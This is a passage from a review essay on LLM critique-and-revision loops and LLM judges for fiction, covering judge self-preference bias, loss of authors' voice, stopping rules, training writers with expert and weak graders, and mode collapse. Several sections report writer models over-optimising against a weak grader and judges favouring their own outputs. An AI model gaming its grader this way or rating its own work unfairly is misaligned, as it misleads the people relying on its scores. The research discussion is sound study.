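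They compared this blind review with four other arrangements on 100 prompts, using the small model Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, and the table shows the average. The last column shows how much the stories differ in meaning from the most similar passages in 1,003 classic science-fiction novels.

| Arrangement | Average score | Distance from classic novels |
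|---|---|---|
| One writer, one attempt | 3.54 | 0.345 |
| A teacher critiques the writers | 3.64 | 0.393 |
| Writers challenge one another's drafts | 3.74 | 0.424 |
| Writers read one another's drafts and update their own | 3.84 | 0.435 |
| Blind review | 4.00 | 0.441 |

Blind review did best on both measures, but the experiment doesn't show that it did so because writers couldn't see one another's revisions. The second-best arrangement let writers see the revisions but also left out explicit critiques, so the critiques could explain the difference. A better comparison would keep the critiques and change only whether writers see one another's revisions. Distance from old novels is also a poor test of the researchers' worry, since three stories can be unlike anything from the 1950s and still resemble one another.

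The single writer had no chance to critique and revise its own draft, so the study can't show whether critiques from others are better than self-critiques. Nine students also rated stories, but only those from blind review, so there is no human comparison of the five arrangements. And since all three writers were copies of one model, they probably missed many of the same flaws when critiquing.

### Losing the author's voice

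Revision can remove things the author wanted to keep. For *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories by ordinary people, averaging 244 words. The three prompts were to improve the story, only to rewrite it, and to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

Van Nuenen measured 13 features of style, such as sentence length and the share of words like "I" and "my". All three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Their rewrites had fewer contractions, first-person pronouns and words like "because" that spell out causes. They also had longer words, a more varied vocabulary and more abstract language. In an invented example, "I was scared because Dad didn't call" becomes "The silence from my father was unsettling."

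Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes 32 per cent smaller on average, but they still shifted the writing in the same direction. The request reduced additions, such as dramatic phrases, more than it reduced the loss of contractions and first-person words. A plain request to rewrite produced the same shift, so the models weren't only correcting faults. Each round of critique and revision could therefore add to the shift, even if every critique is sound.

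*Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) followed scientific abstracts through many rounds of revision. The model made most of its edits in the first few rounds, then changed only small details of punctuation and phrasing. The paper suggests that repeated revision moves a text towards the model's own style. If so, a model may stop making changes only because the text now matches that style.

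The safest way for a writer to keep their voice is to ask the model for critiques and make the changes themselves. If the model has to revise, it helps to limit it to the criticized passage and compare the two versions line by line.

### When a model judges its own revision

In step 5 of the loop, the model decides whether its own revision is an improvement. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) studied a similar loop, which accepts a revision only if the model rates it above the previous version, and found that such loops amplify a model's bias towards its own output.

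Researchers still disagree about how large this bias is. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked eight answers to medical questions, one from each model. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 positions on average.

Some apparent favouritism is really difficulty with the question. A model that has given a poor answer may also be unable to tell good answers from poor ones, so it will sometimes choose its own by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this by replacing the judge's poor answer with an equally poor one from another model:

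excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own poor answer) − P(judge picks another model's poor answer)

On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answer with an average probability of 37.6 per cent, but the excess was only 4.9 percentage points. For Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 43.5 per cent and 22.9 points. When the researchers repeated earlier experiments, about half of the cases of self-preference remained statistically significant.

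*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often prefer their own answers because those answers are better. Harmful self-preference, where a model prefers its own answer even though it is worse, persisted when the model had done badly at the task. In a self-critique loop, a model may therefore be least accurate when judging the drafts that most need revision.

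Models seem to be fairer about corrections that a program can check. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models accepted verified fixes to their own drafts about as readily as a model that hadn't written the draft. The difference was 5.1 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. A program can't check whether cutting a story's ending improves it, so the finding may not apply to that kind of revision.

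### Does a different judge help?

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one family of models for judging and never using it to write. It also warns that some bias may remain, because different models learn from much of the same text.

There is good evidence that models share a taste for text written by models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between descriptions written by people and by models. The models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones in 77 to 95 per cent of cases, while people did so in 36 per cent. Having written a description itself raised a model's preference for it by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin runs a company with a commercial interest in the question.

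Fiction shows a similar pattern. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected readers' ratings of 100 stories written by people and 100 written by models. The readers didn't know which were which, and their average creativity ratings were nearly the same, 3.16 out of 5 for the human stories and 3.27 for the models'. A model judge gave the human stories an average of 4.90 and every model-written story a 5.

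That judge would be useless in a revision loop. If a model's first draft already scores 5, no revision can score higher. A revision that makes a person's story sound more like a model's may gain points even if readers don't like it more. A judge from another company could make the same mistake, so using one is a sensible precaution but doesn't replace human readers.

### When to stop

A model asked to critique a story will nearly always suggest something, so a revision loop needs another reason to stop. Most of the gain usually comes early. When *GIER* (2025) had a model revise its explanations of scientific claims, the share of the relevant evidence it cited rose by 8.3, 5.4 and 1.7 per cent in the first three rounds, rose by 0.1 per cent in the fourth, and fell by 0.9 per cent in the fifth. On questions about privacy policies, the model found more of the relevant sentences in later rounds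 but also included more irrelevant ones. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found clear gains from repeated revision in mathematics, mostly in the first round, but mixed results on open-ended tasks.

Models often stop revising while their work still has shortcomings. In *RefineBench* (2025), most models stopped after three or four turns, although even the best model's pass rate after five turns was below 32 per cent.

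*Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) treats the decision of when to stop revising as a trade-off. Each round uses about the same resources, but the gains shrink, so eventually another round isn't worthwhile. Under these conditions, the best policy uses the same threshold in every round. In the paper's experiments, this policy consistently beat running a fixed number of rounds.

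A simple rule would be to stop after the first revision that gains fewer than 3 points. On the average scores for the children's stories, this rule stops after the second revision with Mistral as editor and after the third with the other four editors. However, the editors gave those scores, so the rule is only as reliable as their scoring.

For a story, the author's answers to the critiques are a better guide to when to stop. Revision should end when the author rejects every new comment, or when a comment would restore something that an earlier round removed, such as an explanation of the theme.

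### Better, or only different?

A revision can fix the fault that the critique identified and damage something else, so a test should start by checking for both. *CraftAlign* (2026), a method for revising AI-written stories, measures whether the intended changes were made and how much else in the story changed. For long scripts, *Plug-and-Play Dramaturge* (2025) warns that local changes can introduce new contradictions. For example, if a revision moves a wedding from June to December, someone has to check that the story no longer has the guests eating in the garden.

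A critic may stop raising an issue even if the revision didn't fix it. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined 22 AI-written research papers before and after revision, and found 117 issues that the first review raised but the second didn't. Two of the researchers independently compared the relevant passages and agreed that the revision had improved 81 of them. In the other 36, nearly a third, they didn't both see an improvement.

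The next step is to find out whether readers prefer the new version. They shouldn't know which version is which, and the order should vary. The choice of rival matters as well:

| The revision competes with | What a win suggests |
|---|---|
| The original draft | The whole process improved the story |
| A revision made without a critique | The critique helped |
| The best of several new drafts that cost as much to make | Revising was a good use of the computing time |

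If readers really prefer the revision 60 per cent of the time, a test needs about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A model could do the comparisons more cheaply, but its mistakes would hide part of the advantage. The best untrained judge in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) agreed with people about 73 per cent of story pairs. If its mistakes were random, it would choose the revision in this proportion of comparisons:

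0.60 × 0.73 + 0.40 × 0.27 ≈ 0.55

Detecting that smaller advantage would take more than 900 comparisons. If the judge makes systematic mistakes because it rates prose higher when it sounds like a model's, more comparisons won't correct them.

Anyone who uses a model as a judge should show it each pair in both orders. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, the order alone decided between 8 and 84 per cent of a model's choices. Another useful test is to have the judge compare a story with a scrambled copy. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, did this with two families of small models. Every judge passed when asked which text was better, but all the trained judges failed when asked which was more creative, and one chose the scrambled words 87 per cent of the time.

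The overall win rate among human readers can still hide a split between people with different tastes, so it helps to ask readers about their tastes beforehand.

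## Using critiques to train a model that writes stories

Repeated critique and revision improves one story, but the model's next first draft will have the same kinds of flaws. Developers can also use critiques to train the model that writes the stories, so that its first drafts improve. The method is similar to training a critic, except that the judge model critiques each story and then scores the story itself. Training then makes stories that score above the average for their prompt more likely.

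The model being trained to write stories receives only the judge's score, not the critique. Suppose the judge criticizes an ending for explaining the theme and gives the story 62, when the average for the prompt is 66. The score shows only that this story was below average, so training may take many more stories to single out explained endings as the cause. The critique helps only if writing it makes the judge's score more accurate.

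### Making an expert's critiques go further

A full training run can need more than 100,000 graded stories. At ten minutes per story, grading them would take an editor over eight years of full-time work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, by Christine Ye and Joe Benton, tests whether a small number of expert critiques can teach a cheaper model to do the grading.

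In the experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B writes stories of about 1,000 words, and a second copy serves as the cheap grader. Claude Opus 4.1 stands in for the human expert. Using Opus made it affordable to run the full version as a comparison, but it means that "real quality" in the study is Opus's opinion, since no people rated the stories.

When Opus graded every story, its average score rose by 39 points out of 100. Ye and Benton treat this as the most the writer could gain, and measure the cheaper methods against it:

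share recovered = rise in Opus's score with the cheaper grader / 39

The untrained grader, which used the same grading prompt as Opus, recovered only 8 per cent, or about 3 points. The scores Opus gave rose at first, then fell within a few hundred training steps as the writer learned to score well with the weak grader. The researchers found this over-optimisation hard to reverse.

Their first remedy was to give the weak grader a better rubric:

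1. Opus critiques and scores ten of the writer's current stories, compares its judgements with the weak grader's, and writes a rubric to bring the two closer.
2. The researchers repeat this to get 20 rubrics, and keep the three that agree best with Opus on other stories.
3. The writer trains for 50 steps on the weak grader's scores.
4. Opus scores 100 new stories. If its average has clearly fallen, training stops and the process returns to step 1. Otherwise the writer trains for another 50 steps.

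Rubrics recovered up to 35 per cent of the gain, but rewriting them later in training added little. By then the weak grader was giving nearly every story close to full marks, so its scores barely differed between stories.

The second remedy was to train the weak grader to write critiques and scores like Opus's. Every few hundred steps, Opus critiqued a batch of the writer's latest stories, and the grader was also trained on those critiques.

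| How the weak grader learned | Share recovered | Points gained | Expert grades needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teaching | 8% | 3 | Only enough to see when to stop |
| Rubrics | Up to 35% | 14 | 50 times fewer than the full run |
| Training on a small set of critiques | About 80% | 31 | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Training on a large set of critiques | 100% | 39 | 3 times fewer |

The critiques need to be updated as the writer model improves. When the researchers restarted the writer's training from scratch, a grader trained only on critiques of the untrained writer's stories didn't recover the full gain, while graders also trained on critiques of later stories did. Critiques of early stories probably teach a grader little about the faults of a better writer.

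In a second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for research experiments. Training the grader on critiques recovered the whole gain with a tenth as many expert grades, but rubrics did no better than the untrained grader alone, which recovered 39 per cent. A stronger grader may need a rubric less. The researchers ran each method only once or twice, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Why graders trained only on scores failed sooner

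Ye and Benton also trained a grader on Opus's scores without the critiques, using as many stories as in the largest version. The grader agreed well with Opus after each update, but within 200 steps of training the writer, Opus's scores for the writer's stories were falling again.

To raise Opus's scores, the grader has to rank stories from the same prompt roughly as Opus would. The researchers estimate the effect of one training step like this:

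change in expert's score ≈ step size × average of (expert's score × grader's advantage)

In an invented example, Opus gives four stories scores of 60, 62, 70 and 72. If the grader's advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1, the average product of advantage and score is (−60 − 62 + 70 + 72) / 4 = 5, so training should raise Opus's scores. If the grader later favours the first and third stories, the average is (60 − 62 + 70 − 72) / 4 = −1, so training should lower them slightly. In practice, the estimate was often positive while Opus's scores were falling, perhaps because faults such as incoherence and excessive length can appear suddenly.

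Critiques may help because a score alone has many possible explanations. If the best early stories happen to have short paragraphs, a grader trained only on scores may learn to reward short paragraphs, and the model writing the stories will then produce them. A critique such as "the hero has no reason to leave home" links a low score to something that will still be a fault in later stories.

The experiment doesn't prove this explanation, because one kind of grader wrote a critique before each score, while the other gave a score immediately. Better evidence comes from a version that didn't use Opus's scores. The weak grader graded stories with access to Opus's critiques, then learned to grade the same way without them. This recovered about 80 per cent of the gain, as much as a similar version that also used the scores. An expert who finds it hard to score a story could therefore just write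 comments.

### When written reasons made judges less accurate

*LitBench* has evidence for the opposite conclusion. Fein and colleagues collected pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories from a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like. The researchers used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

Votes also depend on when a story appeared and how many people saw it, so the researchers dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs with similar totals. They required the winner to be the newer story, since it had less time to collect votes. Longer stories still won 65 per cent of the time, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

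| Judge | Agreement with the votes |
|---|---|
| Trained to score each story | 78% |
| Trained to name the better story | 78% |
| Trained to give reasons, then name the better story | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 73% |

Part of the explanation may be who wrote the reasons. In Ye and Benton's study, Opus explained its own scores, whereas in *LitBench*, GPT-4.1 supplied reasons for choosing between stories that Reddit users had voted on. When GPT-4.1 judged the test pairs by itself, it agreed with the votes only 70 per cent of the time. A judge trained on its reasons may therefore learn its misunderstandings of what Reddit users like.

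*LitBench* tested judges on a fixed set of stories, while Ye and Benton measured how long a grader stayed useful as the writer changed. Their score-only grader also did well on the stories it had just learned from. A judge can be the most accurate on existing stories and still be the easiest for a writer to exploit.

There are signs that *LitBench*'s trained judge would have this problem. Fein and colleagues tested it on five other collections, which consist largely of model-written text. On four of them it was right between 47 and 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories, and asked 46 people to compare those the judge ranked best and worst. People preferred the top-ranked stories only 56.4 per cent of the time. A judge used in training would score model-written stories, so its 78 per cent accuracy on human-written ones is a poor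 guide to how well it would train a model.

### Checking the reasons

Researchers can also discard bad reasons before training a judge model on them. For *Rewarding Creativity*, professional screenwriters chose the better story in more than 4,000 pairs, without saying why. Gemini 2.5 Pro then compared the same stories and gave reasons for its choices. The researchers kept its reasons only if it chose the same story as the screenwriter in both reading orders, which left about 1,400 pairs. They trained the judge on these, then trained it further on the remaining pairs and on others that several models agreed about, with a reward for each correct verdict.

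The finished judge agreed with screenwriters on 68.3 per cent of 500 new pairs. A judge that gave only scores agreed on 54.1 per cent, the reverse of the *LitBench* result. Fein and colleagues don't report filtering GPT-4.1's reasons in this way, so the filter may explain some of the difference. But the score-only judge did barely better than chance, perhaps because it had too few training examples. The screenwriters judged about 4,000 pairs, while *LitBench*'s training set has nearly 44,000.

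The task was also easier to reason about, because each story had to continue an existing plot, follow an outline and stay true to descriptions of the characters. A judge could find factual errors, such as a character taking money that she refuses in the outline. A Reddit story written from a one-line prompt gives a judge less to check.

The researchers then used the judge to train a writer. For each prompt, the judge compared the writer's stories with one picked at random from the same group, and gave +1 to those it preferred and −1 to the rest. On 300 new prompts, people preferred the trained writer's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1 per cent of the time and preferred Gemini's 25.4 per cent of the time; the rest were ties. They also preferred them 62.7 per cent of the time to stories from a writer trained in the same way with the score-only judge. This is better evidence than Opus's scores,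 because people read the stories. But it doesn't show that the reasons themselves helped, because the judge that gave reasons was also much more accurate than the score-only judge.

Since a judge can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, reward the critique as well. They started with 12,000 pairs of answers to general requests, each with a critique by a person. One model learned from these to list the points a good critique should make, including for pairs that no person had critiqued. Another checked each point against the judge's critique:

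critique quality = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it leaves out and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that gets three points right, leaves out one and gets one wrong scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. The judge receives this bonus only if it picks the right answer.

The table shows how often two models trained in this way agreed with the *LitBench* votes.

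| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8% | 67.0% |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Reward for the right verdict and a good critique | 65.7% | 69.6% |

Copying human critiques made both judges worse, possibly because the critiques weren't mainly about fiction. Copying GPT-4.1's reasons had a similar effect in *LitBench*. Rewarding critiques that passed the check made both judges better, but the advantage on stories is uncertain because a simpler method that learned only from people's choices reached 69.3 per cent with Gemma.

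Li and colleagues also used their judges to train another model. Its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a test graded by a model, rose from 15.2 to 21.4. It rose to 19.2 when the judge used in training had been rewarded only for its verdicts.

These studies suggest that developers should check reasons before teaching a judge to imitate them. Reasons seem to help when they come from whoever made the judgement, or when training tests them against something. Researchers still need to train two story-writing models, one with a judge that writes critiques and one with an equally accurate judge that doesn't, and have people compare the stories.

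### The grader's taste

A model trained with a grader learns the grader's preferences, even if people agree with the grader most of the time. Ye and Benton's grading prompt treats philosophical musings as a flaw, so a model trained with it will probably learn to leave a story's theme unexplained, which suits reader B but not reader A.

*LitBench*'s judges learn the preferences of one Reddit forum. Fein and colleagues found that the winning stories more often had witty dialogue, characters' inner thoughts, or jokes about storytelling itself, while the losing stories more often stopped to explain an invented world. The researchers also read 50 pairs themselves and noticed that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. In one very short winner, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens her microphone and pours out shampoo. The joke suits someone scrolling through a forum, but a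 model rewarded for such endings might put one in every story.

A model that writes stories can also learn the mistakes of the model that grades it. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that the German researcher Christoph Heilig found OpenAI's GPT models consistently gave higher ratings to "pseudo-literary" nonsense, even when they reasoned before answering. Training on such ratings would reward the writing model for producing nonsense.

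Critics have found something like this in stories by models. In March 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted a story about AI and grief, written by a new model that he said was good at creative writing. In *MFA vs. LLM*, Michel (2025) reads it as he would a student's work. He likes the premise and a passage in which the narrator loses the memory that selenium tastes of rubber bands. But he finds that the central idea never develops and that many lines sound deep but mean little. One calls Thursday "that liminal day that tastes of almost-Friday". Another passage compares the story to a building, a spell and a piece of tailoring at once.

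*Nostalgebraist's Hydrogen Jukeboxes* (Alexander, 2026) discusses a similar habit in stories by DeepSeek's R1 model. The blogger Nostalgebraist calls the device an "eyeball kick", the poet Allen Ginsberg's term for a flashy phrase that grabs the reader's attention.

Training on a judge's scores could encourage eyeball kicks, because a judge can praise a striking metaphor after reading one sentence but has to follow the whole story to notice that nothing develops. Neither critic shows that such training caused them, and people write such lines too, as Michel remembers from undergraduate poetry.

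People also reward them. The novelist Jeanette Winterson called OpenAI's story "beautiful and moving". *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* discusses a prize-winning story full of metaphors that a critic considers nonsensical. The critic suspects that a model wrote the story, though this is unconfirmed, but is more troubled that the judges praised its "lyrical precision". Using human judges instead of a model might therefore not be enough.

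Michel observes that a reader can swap the words in such lines around without losing anything. A developer could use the same swap as an easy test of a grader, by exchanging the nouns between a story's metaphors and having the grader score both versions. If the scores are the same, the grader is rewarding the sound of the metaphors and not their meaning.

### Good stories that are all alike

In Ye and Benton's experiment, the writer model eventually began writing nearly the same story repeatedly, which is called *mode collapse*, even with Opus grading everything. The researchers chose by hand when to end the run, so the 39-point gain depends partly on how much repetition they were willing to accept.

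Mode collapse doesn't require a mistake by the grader. Suppose that Opus gives stories set at sea an average of 71 and stories set in cities an average of 70. If the writer sets a share p of its stories at sea, its average score is:

71p + 70(1 − p) = 70 + p

The average score is highest when p = 1, so a model that maximizes its score will never write about cities. A preference of 1 point is enough to cause this, even though Opus's scores for the same story varied by 4 or 5 points between gradings.

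Averaging many readers' tastes doesn't solve this, because the writing model then does best by always pleasing the majority. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on Gwern.net, criticizes research on "preference learning" for mostly predicting what is popular and treating disagreement between people as noise.

A critic that reads one story at a time can't detect collapse, where a model's stories become too similar. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that collapsed outputs can be good by every measure that looks at one output at a time. For example, a critique of the model's five-hundredth story about a lonely lighthouse keeper may rightly praise its atmosphere but miss the repetition.

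Lighthouse keepers are a real example of a detail that language models overuse in stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories from plain requests such as "Write a story." At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3 per cent of the stories. Slightly over half had a lighthouse, and 26.5 per cent had a character called Elias. That name was about 900 times as frequent in these stories as in recent published novels.

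The researchers looked for the cause in the published training data of OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. The 11 words appeared in 3.0 per cent of the stories that the model learned to imitate, 8.0 per cent of the preferred stories in its preference training, and 10.9 per cent of the stories in its reinforcement learning. The rise suggests that the later stages favour such stories, but the last figure is still far below 88.3 per cent. Hamilton and Mimno do not settle the cause, but they speculate that models learn to prefer these stories because they are safe, with no adult content or copyrighted characters.

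Poems show the same pattern. For *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. Other habits were specific to one family of models. For example, "plea" appeared in 26 to 53 per cent of Gemma 3's poems but in no more than 2 per cent of any other model's.

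For each model, the most common 1 per cent of words made up 46 to 62 per cent of all words counted, compared with 25 per cent in a collection of human poems. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because this share tends to grow with the size of a collection, and each model wrote about 70,000 poems while the human collection had 1,442.

The models also had much larger vocabularies than they usually used. Even the model with the smallest rhyming vocabulary rhymed 3,794 different words. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy rather than incapable, which gives some hope that better training or prompts could bring out more variety.

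### Protecting variety

A common defence is to penalise the writer for moving too far from the model it was before training. If training runs to completion, the penalty leads to this mix of stories:

new share of a kind of story ∝ old share × e^(score / β)

A larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose that the sea and city stories in the example each made up half of the total before training. With the 1-point preference, training would give 73 per cent sea stories if β = 1 and 99 per cent if β = 0.2. A stronger penalty keeps more variety but limits how much the writer can improve. Ye and Benton trained without this penalty, which may have made the collapse worse. The penalty also can't add variety that the original model lacked, so it would do little for a model that already writes mostly about lighthouses.

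Another option is to reward variety directly. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on human fiction, then had it write ten stories for each prompt. A judge labels each story's genre, style and tone and lists its names. Stories earn a bonus when the group is evenly spread across the labels and when their names are rare in the group. For a story with one name, the name part of the bonus is:

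bonus = (1 − (g − 1) / 9)⁵

where g is the number of the ten stories that use the name. A unique name earns 1, a name in three stories earns 0.28, and a name in all ten earns nothing.

The model could raise this bonus by writing ten bad stories that differ from one another. To prevent that, a story gets the bonus only if it passes at least two of three checks: it follows the prompt, it is complete, and it contains no remarks about the task. Very short or incoherent stories get a penalty instead.

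Three people rated sets of five stories from this method, called DivLM, and from two earlier ones, with scores from 1 to 5:

| Method | Quality | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| DQO | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM | 4.02 | 3.87 |

DDPO shows why the checks matter. Its stories were varied by automatic measures, but fewer than 2 per cent were complete, and people gave it little credit for that variety because the stories were bad.

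Both the human fiction and the rewards contributed to DivLM's results. Without the human fiction, the rewards raised the average variety score by only 18 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for the full method. But the raters didn't see stories from the original model, and ten stories from one prompt covered about two of nine genres before training and still only between three and four afterwards. The quality checks also can't distinguish good metaphors from empty ones, so DivLM could still write fluent but meaningless stories in several genres.

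Users can try to get more varied stories without training the model. The simplest way is to make the model choose its words more randomly, but Solati Dehkordi and Lampos cite earlier findings that this doesn't reliably make stories more varied and can make them less coherent. The essay on Gwern.net suggests summarising each story in a line, then asking for another that is "not like any of these". This works as a prompt and also as a test, because a model with little variety should soon run out of new stories. The essay doesn't report any results.

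A critic could also read the stories as a set and point out, for example, that seven out of ten have a keeper called Elias and nine end with someone looking at the sea. Anyone can check those claims by counting, and a developer could subtract points from the stories that repeat the pattern. DivLM's judge already does part of this with its labels and names, but it wouldn't detect the similar endings.

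More variety still wouldn't guarantee that A gets explained endings. For that, a developer could train one grader on A's comments and another on B's, then use each to train a separate writer. Ye and Benton's results suggest that comments without scores could be enough. But even their smallest version started with critiques of 3,000 stories, far more than most readers would write.
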